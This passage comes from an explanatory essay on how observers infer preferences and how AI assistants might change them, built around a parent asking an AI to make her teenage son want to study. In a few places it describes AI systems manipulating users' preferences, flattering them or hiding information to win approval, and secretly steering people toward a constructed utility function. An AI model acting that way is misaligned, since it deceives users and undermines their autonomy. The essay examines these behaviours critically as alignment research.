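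Other ways of measuring simplicity don't obviously do better. Preferring simple planners favours the explanation that Alice does everything perfectly, and preferring simple rewards favours the explanation that she wants nothing. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow a mixture, such as one in which Alice wants nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wants to do exactly what she does.

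Some readers of Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. One of them had used a knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and he suggested discarding any explanation on which he would rather have stabbed himself. Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular reward is easy, but so many others remain that finding a reasonable one would take a huge amount of information. The example also relies on the reader knowing that he didn't want to stab himself, which he didn't learn by watching himself make a sandwich.

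Another suggestion was to assume that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out an Alice who fails at everything, but not an Alice who does everything perfectly. The assumption could also be false when a lot is at stake. Another commenter pointed out that people's actions might be making some disaster more likely than random actions would, in ways that nobody understands. The assumption would then imply that people want the disaster.

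### How people manage anyway

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and claims that saying an agent has preferences is an interpretation of it, not a fact about the world. He builds on Dennett's intentional stance, but he wants to satisfy an agent's preferences, not just predict what it will do. He thinks people have a kind of "empathy machine" that interprets others by assuming they are similar to oneself, which makes human motives seem simple. Similarly, people who found anger easy to imagine may have found an angry god a simpler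 explanation for thunder than electromagnetism. An AI without this machinery might predict people perfectly and still conclude that everything they did was fully rational.

A reader called Veedrac objected that there is a plain fact about whether someone prefers a happy life to one of pure agony. Even if we measure temperature on a scale where hotter things get lower numbers, there is still a fact about which of two kettles is hotter. Armstrong replied that an outside observer wouldn't find any specific set of preferences in people, and that it is enough for people to have preferences from their own perspective. Veedrac then asked whether an observer who fully understood what people feel would also fail to find one.

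The theorem is about behaviour, so if wanting something consists partly in feeling a certain way about it, two explanations that agree about everything Alice does could disagree about something real. Even on a behavioural account, some of the five explanations seem impossible. If wanting money means being disposed to do whatever one thinks will get it, nobody could want to avoid money and reliably act as though they were trying to get it. But that account still allows the explanation that Alice does everything perfectly, which is useless to anyone who wants to help her when she makes a mistake. Armstrong could also say that choosing an account of wanting is itself a normative assumption.

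Identifying the shared assumptions may be no easier than identifying preferences. If Alice's behaviour doesn't show what she wants, an observer's behaviour doesn't show how he decides what she wants, since many ways of deciding would lead him to the same judgments. Armstrong accepts that neither task is easier, but thinks both are possible if one looks inside the agent as well as at its behaviour.

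To show how this might work, Armstrong and Mindermann describe two computer programs that could be playing Alice's hand. The first estimates her chance of winning from her cards and the cards on the table, and calls if it's above 50 per cent. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it's *below* 50 per cent. Both call Bob's bet, but it seems clear that the first wants money and the second wants to lose to Bob.

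This works only if the labels in the programs mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no labels. Someone who found a pattern in Alice's brain that represented a wish for Bob to win would also have to find out whose wish it was. If Alice has spent the evening wondering what Bob wants, her brain presumably represents his wishes as well as her own.

Even complete knowledge of a machine's mechanism isn't always enough to tell what it wants. In another of Armstrong's examples, a machine keeps pressing one button until an observer operates a switch, then presses a different one. The switch might have overridden what the machine wanted, freed it to do what it had wanted all along, or changed what it wanted. The machine's whole program fits all three descriptions. Looking inside helps more with Alice because her program contains an estimate of whether she will win, so we can check how she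 uses it. The same kind of question comes up when Prude starts enjoying novels he used to disapprove of, and people look at what he was thinking at the time to judge whether Lewd changed his taste or revealed it.

### Does he want to help, or just want the box moved?

Children begin making judgments like these very early. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, describes puppet shows in which one character tries to climb a hill or open a box with a toy inside, and others help or get in the way. Infants tend to look at and reach for the helpers. They may be responding to what the puppets seem to want, or to something simpler about how the puppets move. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, studied this question in 10-month-olds and compared their responses with a model that infers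 the puppets' motives.

The reasoning in such models is the same as Amy's when she found Bob at the sink. Suppose Dora is pushing a heavy box out of an office corridor, and her colleague Emil joins in. He might want to help Dora, or he might just want the box out of the corridor. An observer at first thinks these equally likely. Either wish would give Emil a 0.8 chance of joining in, so seeing him do it doesn't favour either explanation.

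The next day Dora decides that she wants the box back, and Emil helps her push it back into the corridor. The chance of this is 0.8 if he wants to help her, but only 0.1 if he wants the corridor clear. The probability that he wants to help is now

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.32/0.36 = 0.89.

The observer learns more on the second day because Dora wants something different and the corridor is no longer the way she wants it. Similarly, watching someone help a friend get something they both want is poor evidence of kindness.

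The figure of 0.89 applies only if Emil has one of the two wishes the observer considered. He might instead want Dora to like him, and that wish could also give him a 0.8 chance of helping on each day. If all three wishes were equally likely at the start, then after the two days there would be a 47 per cent chance that he wants to help, a 47 per cent chance that he wants her to like him, and a 6 per cent chance that he wants the corridor clear.

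### Helping and hindering in a maze

In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues tested whether adults' judgments follow this sort of reasoning. They animated two characters, Small and Large, moving around a maze with a flower and a tree. Small wanted to reach one or the other. Large either wanted to reach one of them too, or wanted to help or hinder Small. Large could push Small and move a boulder that blocked some of the paths. Small could do neither, and about 40 per cent of his attempts to move failed.

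In the model, Large's reward for an action is

R(Large) = ρ × (the reward Large expects Small to get) − (the cost of the action).

The weight ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. It plays the same role as the weight that Tomas puts on Ines's satisfaction, but there is no loop, because Small doesn't care about Large's reward. Moving lowers Large's reward by 1, and staying put lowers it by 0.1. Leaving aside later moves, a helper with a weight of 3 should therefore move if moving raises Small's expected reward by more than 0.3.

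The model assumes that characters usually choose the actions that best serve their goals, with occasional slips. It calculates how likely Large's movements would be under each possible goal and then uses Bayes' rule, as in the example of Emil. The assumption about how characters act also avoids the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because far fewer rewards fit the movements when the planner is mostly fixed in advance.

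Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, each cut off at four points, which made 96 clips. After each clip they chose one of four goals for Large (flower, tree, helping or hindering) and rated their confidence. In one scenario, Large walked over both the flower and the tree, so he could have been heading for either. When he stepped back to block Small's way, most people decided he was hindering.

Ullman and colleagues compared their model with another that used only ten visual cues, such as how far Large had just moved and whether he was getting closer to Small. Baker (2008) had already noted that such cues can mislead, because someone fleeing a pursuer may have to run towards him if the only way out of a corner is past him. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 would be a perfect match.

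| | Model that infers goals from plans | Model that uses visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals, after the complete video | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The cues were slightly better for judging whether Large wanted the flower or the tree, but they were poor at separating helping from hindering. This makes sense because a helper and a hinderer may both walk up to Small and push him, and the difference is whether he wants to go that way. The researchers also gave the cue model an advantage by fitting it directly to people's answers. When they fitted it only to scenarios where no boulder moved and tested it on the others, the correlation fell to 0.42.

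People's judgments differed from the planning model's output in one case. Small was already close to the flower, and Large came up from below, pushed him one step towards it and then went off to the tree. People took this as a strong sign that Large was helping. Under the model it was not strong evidence, because Small would probably have reached the flower anyway and Large could have saved himself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help others towards goals they are unlikely to reach, while a helper in the model acts only if there is some chance of success. The model's definition of helping seems too narrow in both respects. A friend who carries one of ten bags, or sits up with someone revising for an exam they have no hope of passing, is still trying to help.

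These results show that the model predicts what people think Large wants. They can't show that people are right, because Large is a shape on a screen and doesn't want anything. This fits Armstrong's view fairly well. Twenty people can agree about the motives of something that has none if they all interpret movement in the same way. But if the character were a person, there could still be a fact about what they want.

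### Choosing among 526 utility functions

People sometimes need to know how much someone cares about others, as well as whether they are helping on a particular occasion. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people learn this from dictator games with two options, each of which gives one amount to the chooser and another to the other player.

In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters make such choices and predicted what they would choose next. One character wanted both players to have as much as possible, and one cared only about his own payoff. A competitive character wanted more for himself and less for the other player, and a masochistic one wanted less for himself. The same choice often fits several characters. If an option gives the chooser 4 points more and the other player 2 points more, all but the masochist will take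 it. An option that costs the chooser 2 points and the other player 4 appeals only to the competitive character and the masochist.

Stanley and colleagues' model assigns a probability to every combination of weights that a character might put on the two payoffs, and updates these probabilities after each choice. They compared it with models that have no memory or never learn, and with models that sort characters into a few types. The scores measure how badly each model predicted what the *participants* would say, so lower is better.

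| How the model predicts a character's choices | Score |
|---|---|
| Considers a wide range of weights and updates after each choice | 5,811 |
| Sorts characters into a few types (the best of over 15,000 such models) | about 8,470 |
| Has expectations but never updates them | 10,684 |
| Uses only the most recent choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |
| Sorts characters into good and evil | 14,640 |
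| Knows in advance which four characters there are | 17,381 |

The model that knew the characters in advance was the worst at predicting the participants, who had to learn about the characters from scratch, though it should have been excellent at predicting the characters themselves. People seem to combine what they expect with what they see, and to think of generosity as a matter of degree. The comparison with the good-and-evil model is less impressive than it looks, because Stanley and colleagues fitted their own model's starting beliefs to the participants but used fixed starting beliefs for the good-and-evil model. Their search through more than 15,000 sets of types is a fairer test, because they fitted the starting beliefs there too.

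In the second experiment, 73 students played in groups of four to eight and took turns choosing and predicting each other's choices. The payoffs varied randomly from 1 to 5, so there were 625 possible games. Varying the payoffs this widely helps separate motives that look the same in the usual version of the game, where the players divide a fixed sum. Someone who picks 3 points each over 5 for himself and 1 for the other player might care about the other player or might just dislike being ahead. But if the alternative to 3 each is 3 for himself and 5 for the other player, caring about the other player gives him a reason to choose the alternative, and disliking being ahead doesn't. Someone who hates being behind would choose 3 each.

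Stanley and colleagues wrote 526 utility functions by switching 17 features on and off, such as whether people care about inequality or treat gains and losses differently. They ranked the functions by how well they fitted the students' choices and predictions, with a penalty for each extra parameter. The winner has seven parameters. Writing x for the chooser's payoff and y for the other player's, its value for option A when the alternative is B is

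U(A) = s(x_A − x_B)^c + t(y_A − y_B)^d − g·max(y_A − x_A, 0)^k − h·max(x_A − y_A, 0)^k.

The weight s measures how much the chooser cares about his own payoff, and t how much he cares about the other player's. The weight g measures how much he dislikes being behind, and h how much he dislikes being ahead. The exponents c, d and k allow large differences to count for more or less than in proportion to their size.

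Most students cared somewhat about the other player's payoff, but gave their own about nine times as much weight. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what economists usually assume. They correctly predicted that other players would be mostly self-interested, but expected those players to mind being behind more than being ahead. Like the Saudi husbands, they were wrong about what the people around them wanted, expecting more envy and less guilt than there was.

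The winning function isn't clearly the right one for each student. It closes 95.4 per cent of the gap between chance and giving every student the function that fits him best. But when Stanley and colleagues allowed a second function, which counts gains and losses from the middle payoff of 3, it fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the winner. They also ranked the functions without learning, to keep the calculation manageable, and the earlier test of learning used only the weights s and t. So the evidence that people update their beliefs and the evidence for this function come from different tests.

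Like the maze study, this one assumes that people generally choose what they value more. Suppose a student mixed up the two columns of numbers and kept choosing the option that gave the other player more, thinking that amount was his own. He would appear extremely generous under the model, though an observer who knew about the mistake would think he was selfish.

### Caring about what someone wants

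Stanley and colleagues deliberately leave out many social motives, including reciprocity, reputation, self-image and intentions. Responders in the ultimatum game seemed to care about what a proposer had chosen not to offer, and the winning function has no term for this. The function also measures concern for the other player's *points*, so a chooser counts as generous for giving points to somebody who doesn't want them and as selfish for keeping points because the other player asked him to.

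Neither study includes wishes about what the other person should want. Large can move Small to the flower, but he can't make Small like flowers. His reward depends on how much Small gets of what Small already wants, so changing ρ only makes him more or less helpful. To represent a wish that Small want the flower, Large would need a reward that depends on Small's goal and a way to change that goal. Participants would also need a fifth answer, since the four they had would have forced them to call this helping or hindering, or to say that Large wanted the flower himself.

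Small can't have wishes about Large's motives either. Ullman and colleagues assume that Large considers Small's plans, but that Small predicts Large's moves without considering what Large wants. Small therefore can't hope that Large will want to help him, the way Amy hopes that her husband will want to do the dishes. To want Bob to want her, Alice would need to think about what he thinks of her, and perhaps about whether he has noticed that she is trying to impress him.

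The students in Stanley and colleagues' experiment did form *beliefs* about other people's preferences, which the experiment measured separately from what the students wanted for themselves. But a student can predict that another player will be selfish without minding it. If students could choose whom to play with next, as in Ji's proposed experiment, their choices would show which preferences they liked in other people, although they might like generosity only for the points it brought them.

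Emil could also have a wish of this kind. Suppose he wants Dora to *want* a clear corridor. He would help her move the box out and be reluctant to help her bring it back, so over those two days he would probably act just like someone who only wanted the box moved. To tell these wishes apart, an observer needs a situation in which one comes true and the other doesn't. Say the building manager throws the box away and bans boxes from the corridor for good, but Dora still thinks the corridor was the best place for it. If Emil only wanted the corridor clear, he has what he wanted and no reason to bring it up again. If he still tries to persuade her that boxes don't belong in corridors, he probably cares what she wants, or at least whether she agrees with him.

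## An assistant asked to make a teenager want to study

Emil can only argue with Dora about boxes in corridors, but a parent could now ask an AI to do the arguing. Suppose Marta pays for an AI assistant, and her 15-year-old son Jonah talks to it most evenings about homework and much else. He has exams in June. One night Marta types, "Get Jonah to want to study."

Like Tomas and Helen, Marta hasn't said what would count as wanting to study. Each of the four tests gives the assistant a different aim, and it could achieve any of them in a way that would horrify her.

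| Test | What the assistant would aim at | A way of achieving it that Marta would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Jonah chooses to study when he could do something else | Paying him in game credits for every hour at his desk |
| Claims | Jonah says he wants to study | Raising the subject every evening until he learns which answer ends the conversation |
| Feelings | Jonah looks forward to studying and is sorry to miss it | Turning his revision into jokes and easy quizzes, which he loves and learns nothing from |
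| Coherence | What Jonah does, says and feels all fit someone who wants to study | Convincing him that he is worthless without top marks, so that he drops his band and his friends and is happy only at his desk |

Requiring Jonah to pass every test wouldn't solve the problem, because in the last row he does pass them all. Marta still minds how he came to want to study and what it has done to the rest of his life. She didn't mention this in her request, and hardly anyone could list in advance every method they would hate. The assistant also has to consider Jonah, who hasn't asked for anything.

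### Whether an assistant could do it

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems change people's minds. Their experiments resemble Marta's request in that the researchers told a model which view to promote, and the person it talked to had no say in the choice.

In the first three experiments, adults rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further people moved towards the proposal than others who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

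| Who did the persuading | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and people were very bad at telling when their partner had made things up.

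A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 could be chance. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

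So an assistant might well talk Jonah into an evening's revision, but one conversation probably won't make him want to study next autumn. But he talks to his assistant most evenings, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or build on it. They also involved only adults and strangers. Jonah has presumably heard the main facts in favour of passing exams, so a lot of information may do less for him than it did for people who had barely thought about a policy. Marta may also have an advantage over any machine, since people can be unusually responsive to someone they know and trust.

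### When Jonah wishes he wanted to

The assistant also needs to know what Jonah wants now. He says every day that he wants to get on with his algebra, then plays the drums until ten. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what a person wants while working with them. The method assumes that people know their own reward functions and try to maximise them. When someone's words and actions conflict, the system could take either as showing what the person really wants, and Armstrong sees nothing in the method that favours either.

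Armstrong suggests starting with the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals and then correcting them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one. For example, Marta wants top marks for Jonah partly because her sister's children got them, and she is ashamed of this. Armstrong would call the comparison an "unendorsed factor", since it affects her decisions and she would rather it didn't. People also want their decisions to have properties those decisions lack, such as consistency over time. On Sunday, for instance, Marta promises Jonah his Wednesday evenings off, then takes them back when Wednesday comes.

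This approach keeps a system from imposing its own ideas about what is rational. The system treats Jonah's drumming as a distraction only if he thinks of it that way. Otherwise, drumming stays among his preferences, however badly he does in June as a result.

When preferences of different orders conflict, Armstrong lets the higher one prevail, because it isn't clear how to weigh them against each other. He also shows that a third level may be needed. For example, many people would like their choice between two things not to depend on a third that they don't choose, but a still higher preference can make an exception for politeness like that of Sen's dinner guest.

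Armstrong is ranking the preferences of one person, so the ranking doesn't put Marta's wish above Jonah's. Jonah's wish is about drums, and Marta's is second-order because it is about what Jonah wants, but that gives it no authority over him. A system that gave precedence to every preference about a preference, whoever held it, would let Lewd overrule Prude whenever Lewd cared about Prude's tastes.

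There is also a good argument against letting a person's higher-order preferences override their lower-order ones. Suppose Jonah does wish he wanted to study. If the assistant gets him to do an hour of algebra that he doesn't want to do, his wish is no closer to coming true, because it was a wish about what he wants. The wish gives him a reason to do things that might change what he wants, such as revising with a friend who makes algebra fun, but no extra reason to do algebra tonight.

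This is clearer if Jonah ranks his tastes and his evenings together, as Pivato's drinkers do. He might put enjoying algebra and doing it first, disliking algebra and playing the drums second, and disliking algebra and doing it last. If the assistant can't change his taste by this evening, this ranking favours the drums. The rule that higher orders prevail would send him to his desk and give him the outcome he likes least. (He may of course have other reasons to revise, such as wanting to pass.)

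In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that second-order desires are just more desires, with no special standing when they conflict with others. Sometimes the second-order desire is the one a person should give up. A. C. W. Bethel imagined someone who wants a Porsche, wishes he didn't, and concludes that he should get rid of the wish because it is spoiling his fun. Jonah might similarly decide that he wishes he liked algebra only because his mother keeps sighing. If a second-order preference deserves deference, it is probably because the person has thought hard about it, and people can think hard about their first-order preferences too.

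### Building a preference for Jonah

In 2019 Armstrong set out a longer plan, in which higher-order preferences no longer automatically override lower-order ones. It starts with "partial preferences", which compare two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as passing or failing an exam. Armstrong looks for these comparisons in a person's mental models. This avoids the problem raised by his own earlier result, that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what someone wants, but he has to choose to treat those models as the place where preferences are.

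To find Jonah's partial preferences, the system would ask him short hypothetical questions or predict his answers. The questions have to be short because a long conversation could create the preference it was supposed to find. The system would then group similar comparisons, extend them to situations he hasn't considered, put them on a common scale and add them up according to their weights. His preferences about his preferences would raise or lower those weights.

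Suppose the teenager's preference for spending the evening on drumming rather than algebra has a weight of 5, and his preference for passing over failing, counting only the difference one evening makes, has a weight of 3. He drums. A strong wish to be less ruled by his moods might reduce the first weight to 2.5, and then he would study algebra. A faint wish might only reduce it to 4.5, and he would still drum.

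The sum is a utility function for Jonah at a particular time. Armstrong regards it as something the procedure constructs, and he doesn't assume Jonah already had one. Designers could group or scale Jonah's answers differently and get a different function. Armstrong hopes that any sensible version would avoid disasters. It probably would rule out the last row of Marta's table, since Jonah has strong preferences about his friends. But whether he wants to study tonight is a much closer question and could easily depend on the designers' choices.

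The procedure also corrects for false beliefs. In Armstrong's example, someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. The system would keep happiness and respect as preferences and discourage the date if it would bring neither. If Marta wants Jonah to want to study because she thinks studying will get him a good job, the assistant would aim at the job and might suggest an apprenticeship. She might be grateful, unless she also wanted him to love learning for its own sake.

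Armstrong admits that people tend to reject values imposed on them, even values they might otherwise accept. If the assistant on a 15-year-old's phone tells him what he really wants, he will almost certainly deny it. Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the function so that they accept it. He also suggests that if the function is fairly safe, we might want the system to manipulate people subtly towards it. A reader replied that anyone who found out would trust the system less and want to rebel even more. That seems true of Jonah.

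### Adding Marta's wish to Jonah's

That plan covers one person at a time, but Marta and Jonah want different things. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers how to combine several people's utilities and notes that many preferences are about what other people do or experience. He describes three options. Suppose Marta would gain 5 points if Jonah came to want to study, and Jonah, as he is now, would lose 3.

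The simplest option is to add up all the points. The total is +2, so the assistant should go ahead. If a grandmother would also gain 2 points, the total rises to +4, so Jonah's objection counts for less as more relatives take an interest in him. Armstrong similarly worries about giving too much strength to a majority.

A second option is to leave out all preferences about other people. Only Jonah's −3 remains, so the assistant leaves him alone. But this would also leave out anyone's preference that other people have basic human rights.

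The third option leaves out only anti-altruistic preferences, such as wanting someone to suffer. This is close to Harsanyi's rule, and Armstrong thinks most people might accept it as a compromise. Marta means well, so her 5 points count and the total is +2 again. But he admits that anti-altruistic preferences are hard to identify, because wanting a higher status is difficult to separate from wanting others to have a lower one. For example, if Marta wants Jonah to come top of a class of 30, she wants the other 29 children to come below him.

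None of these options takes account of Marta being Jonah's mother, so a neighbour who felt as strongly would count just as much. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss a way of representing such relationships. They point out that people sometimes take account of others only for convenience, as when they follow a norm to avoid trouble. A parent's concern for a child is different, because it is part of what the parent wants. A recursive model represents this by putting Jonah's weighted utility function inside Marta's, as in the equations for Tomas and Ines. Those equations have a sensible solution only if the weights aren't too large. An assistant with such a model could predict that Marta wouldn't want her wish to come true if it made Jonah miserable.

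Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because it still treats preferences as basic and provides no way to assess whether an influence on them is good. Suppose Jonah stopped wanting to study when his friends began laughing at boys who do. The model can represent that his preference depends on theirs, but it gives the assistant no reason to favor either the preference he has now or the one he would have among kinder friends.

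A weight on Jonah's utility function can't express Marta's request, just as a weight on Ines's couldn't express Tomas's wish that she want to go to his concert.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that people have negotiated. They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate higher. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and a rater can judge an answer good in these ways without wanting it for herself.

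On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it leaves hard choices to the person who has to make them. It respects the values behind a request and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects people other than the user. If an angry user wants to hurt somebody, the assistant might try to dissuade him, and might refuse if he asks it to do the harm directly.

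Such an assistant would probably begin by asking Marta what worries her. It might suggest she find out whether something happened at school, and she might learn that Jonah stopped following algebra in October and is too embarrassed to say so. The assistant could offer him help with October's work, and it would refuse to secretly try to change his feelings. This seems much better than anything in the table, and it doesn't require a theory of what wanting is.

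But it isn't obvious which role the assistant has. Few people find it sinister when a good tutor tries to make pupils like the subject, but most would if Marta's secretary befriended her son to change his tastes. The same assistant could be Jonah's tutor at seven o'clock and Marta's secretary at nine. Parents and teenagers would probably write different standards for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people disagree about what is harmful, those most directly affected might have more say, which would favour the teenagers here.

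### Which Jonah should judge the result?

Even a tutor who acts openly may change what a pupil wants, and the pupil would then judge the result by those changed preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The standard model of a system that makes decisions over time is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the reward function also depends on θ, a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same person can score the same step differently at different times. If no policy is best according to every θ that the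 person could reach, the situation is "normatively ambiguous".

In their main example, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and welcome afterwards. In a similar case with a teenager, Jonah, the assistant chooses each week whether to push him, with nightly talks about how much depends on his marks, or leave him alone. Jonah starts out relaxed and scores a week of pushing at −10. After one such week he becomes driven, and then scores a week of pushing at +10. He scores a week of being left alone at 0 in either state, and after such a week he is relaxed again. The assistant plans four weeks ahead.

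| Who scores each week | Pushing every week | Leaving him alone every week |
|---|---|---|
| Jonah as he is that week | −10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 |
| Jonah as he is at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 | 0 |
| Jonah as he was at the start | −10 − 10 − 10 − 10 = −40 | 0 |

The first row resembles recommendation systems that try to maximise clicks over time. The second resembles training on people's judgments of answers they have already read, which can reward a model for flattering them or hiding things from them.

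The third row protects only the preferences Jonah starts with, though it seems the safest. If Marta's efforts over a term had already made him driven, the assistant would keep pushing him, and would make him driven again if a holiday relaxed him. Serving a person's initial preferences also doesn't always preserve them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

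They compare eight objectives and find serious faults in each. Designers who score the assistant by the preferences Jonah would have developed without it give up on improving those preferences, as do designers who forbid any departure from that path. An assistant that looked only one week ahead would leave relaxed Jonah alone, but it would be bad at anything that takes longer, and some undesirable influence, such as clickbait, works immediately. The designers could also choose one version of Jonah as the authority, but they would have to justify the choice.

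The eighth objective, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. Relaxed Jonah objects to any pushing, so the assistant does nothing.

No formula based on these scores alone can distinguish teaching from bullying, because the same scores fit both. Suppose that instead of pushing Jonah, the assistant gives him patient lessons, which he dislikes for a week and enjoys from then on. The scores are unchanged, so every objective gives the same answer as before, although most parents would welcome the lessons. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that retelling their own example can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

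All of this assumes that Jonah's scores count. If Marta is the user, a system might learn only *her* reward function. Jonah is then part of the environment, and changing what he wants doesn't count as influencing the reward. Even ParetoUD would allow pushing him if every version of Marta liked it at least as much as the system doing nothing.

Marta might also be easier for such a system to change than Jonah. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant asked to help a woman eat healthily. It learns that soothing her health worries leaves her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. Marta's assistant could similarly persuade her that exams don't matter much, and she would stop complaining about Jonah's drumming.

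Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent preferences about influence only indirectly. They suggest that it might help to let reward functions score the change from one reward function to another. Marta's wish fits this form. She would give a high score if Jonah came to like algebra because somebody finally explained it well, and a low score if he came to want it out of fear.

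### Limits on how far it may change him

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also want to judge how a system changes people. They consider ParetoUD too cautious, since doing nothing always satisfies it. They also think any system people use a lot will influence what its users want. They propose pursuing the person's well-being, as far as the system can estimate it, within limits on how the system may change that person.

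They divide preferences into layers. Jonah, for example, has short-term wants (to drum tonight), practical goals (to pass in June), an identity (he is a musician) and values (he doesn't let his band down). They also distinguish what a system decides to do from how its interface presents things, because designers and institutions control the interface. For example, if the quizzes in Marta's table come with a counter that resets when Jonah misses a day, someone at the company added that counter.

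Kanwal and Tran propose five limits. The last row of Marta's table, where Jonah thinks he is worthless without top marks, is a useful test of them.

| Limit | What it requires | Does it rule out the last row? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers don't conflict too much | Probably not, once he has given up whatever competed with studying |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't object too much, looking back from the end | No, if driven Jonah is glad of the change |
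| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far from where a chosen baseline would have taken them | Yes, if the limit is strict |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual beliefs behind the preferences don't become less accurate | Only if the assistant misled him about facts, such as who gets jobs |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When it is unclear what the person wants, the system keeps their options open | Probably, since he has lost his band and his friends |

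The first two limits fail because they rely on the preferences the assistant gave Jonah. Bounded influence does better because it compares him with what he would have been like otherwise. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the setting, and that in education it might be a human tutor.

Suppose Jonah wants to study 2 hours a week at the start. With a tutor, this would probably rise to 3, 4 and then 5 hours over the next three weeks, and with the assistant to 5, 7 and 9. The gaps between the tutor and the assistant, including the start, are 0, 2, 3 and 4 hours, which add up to 9. The assistant passes if the limit on the total is 10 and fails if it is 8.

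A second limit applies to the gap at each moment. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed, but their formula doesn't measure speed. With a limit of 4 hours, the assistant could create a 4-hour gap overnight without breaking the limit, but if it widened the gap by half an hour a week, it would break the limit in the ninth week. The formula also ignores direction, so making Jonah want to study 4 hours less than he would with a tutor counts the same as making him want to study 4 hours more.

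Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large these limits should be, and Marta and Jonah would probably choose different ones. They also expect the problem to be harder with several users, because their preferences develop together. If Jonah starts to enjoy algebra, Marta may stop nagging him, and he may then enjoy it more. A limit on how far the assistant may change one person's preferences would have to account for the effect of changing the other's.
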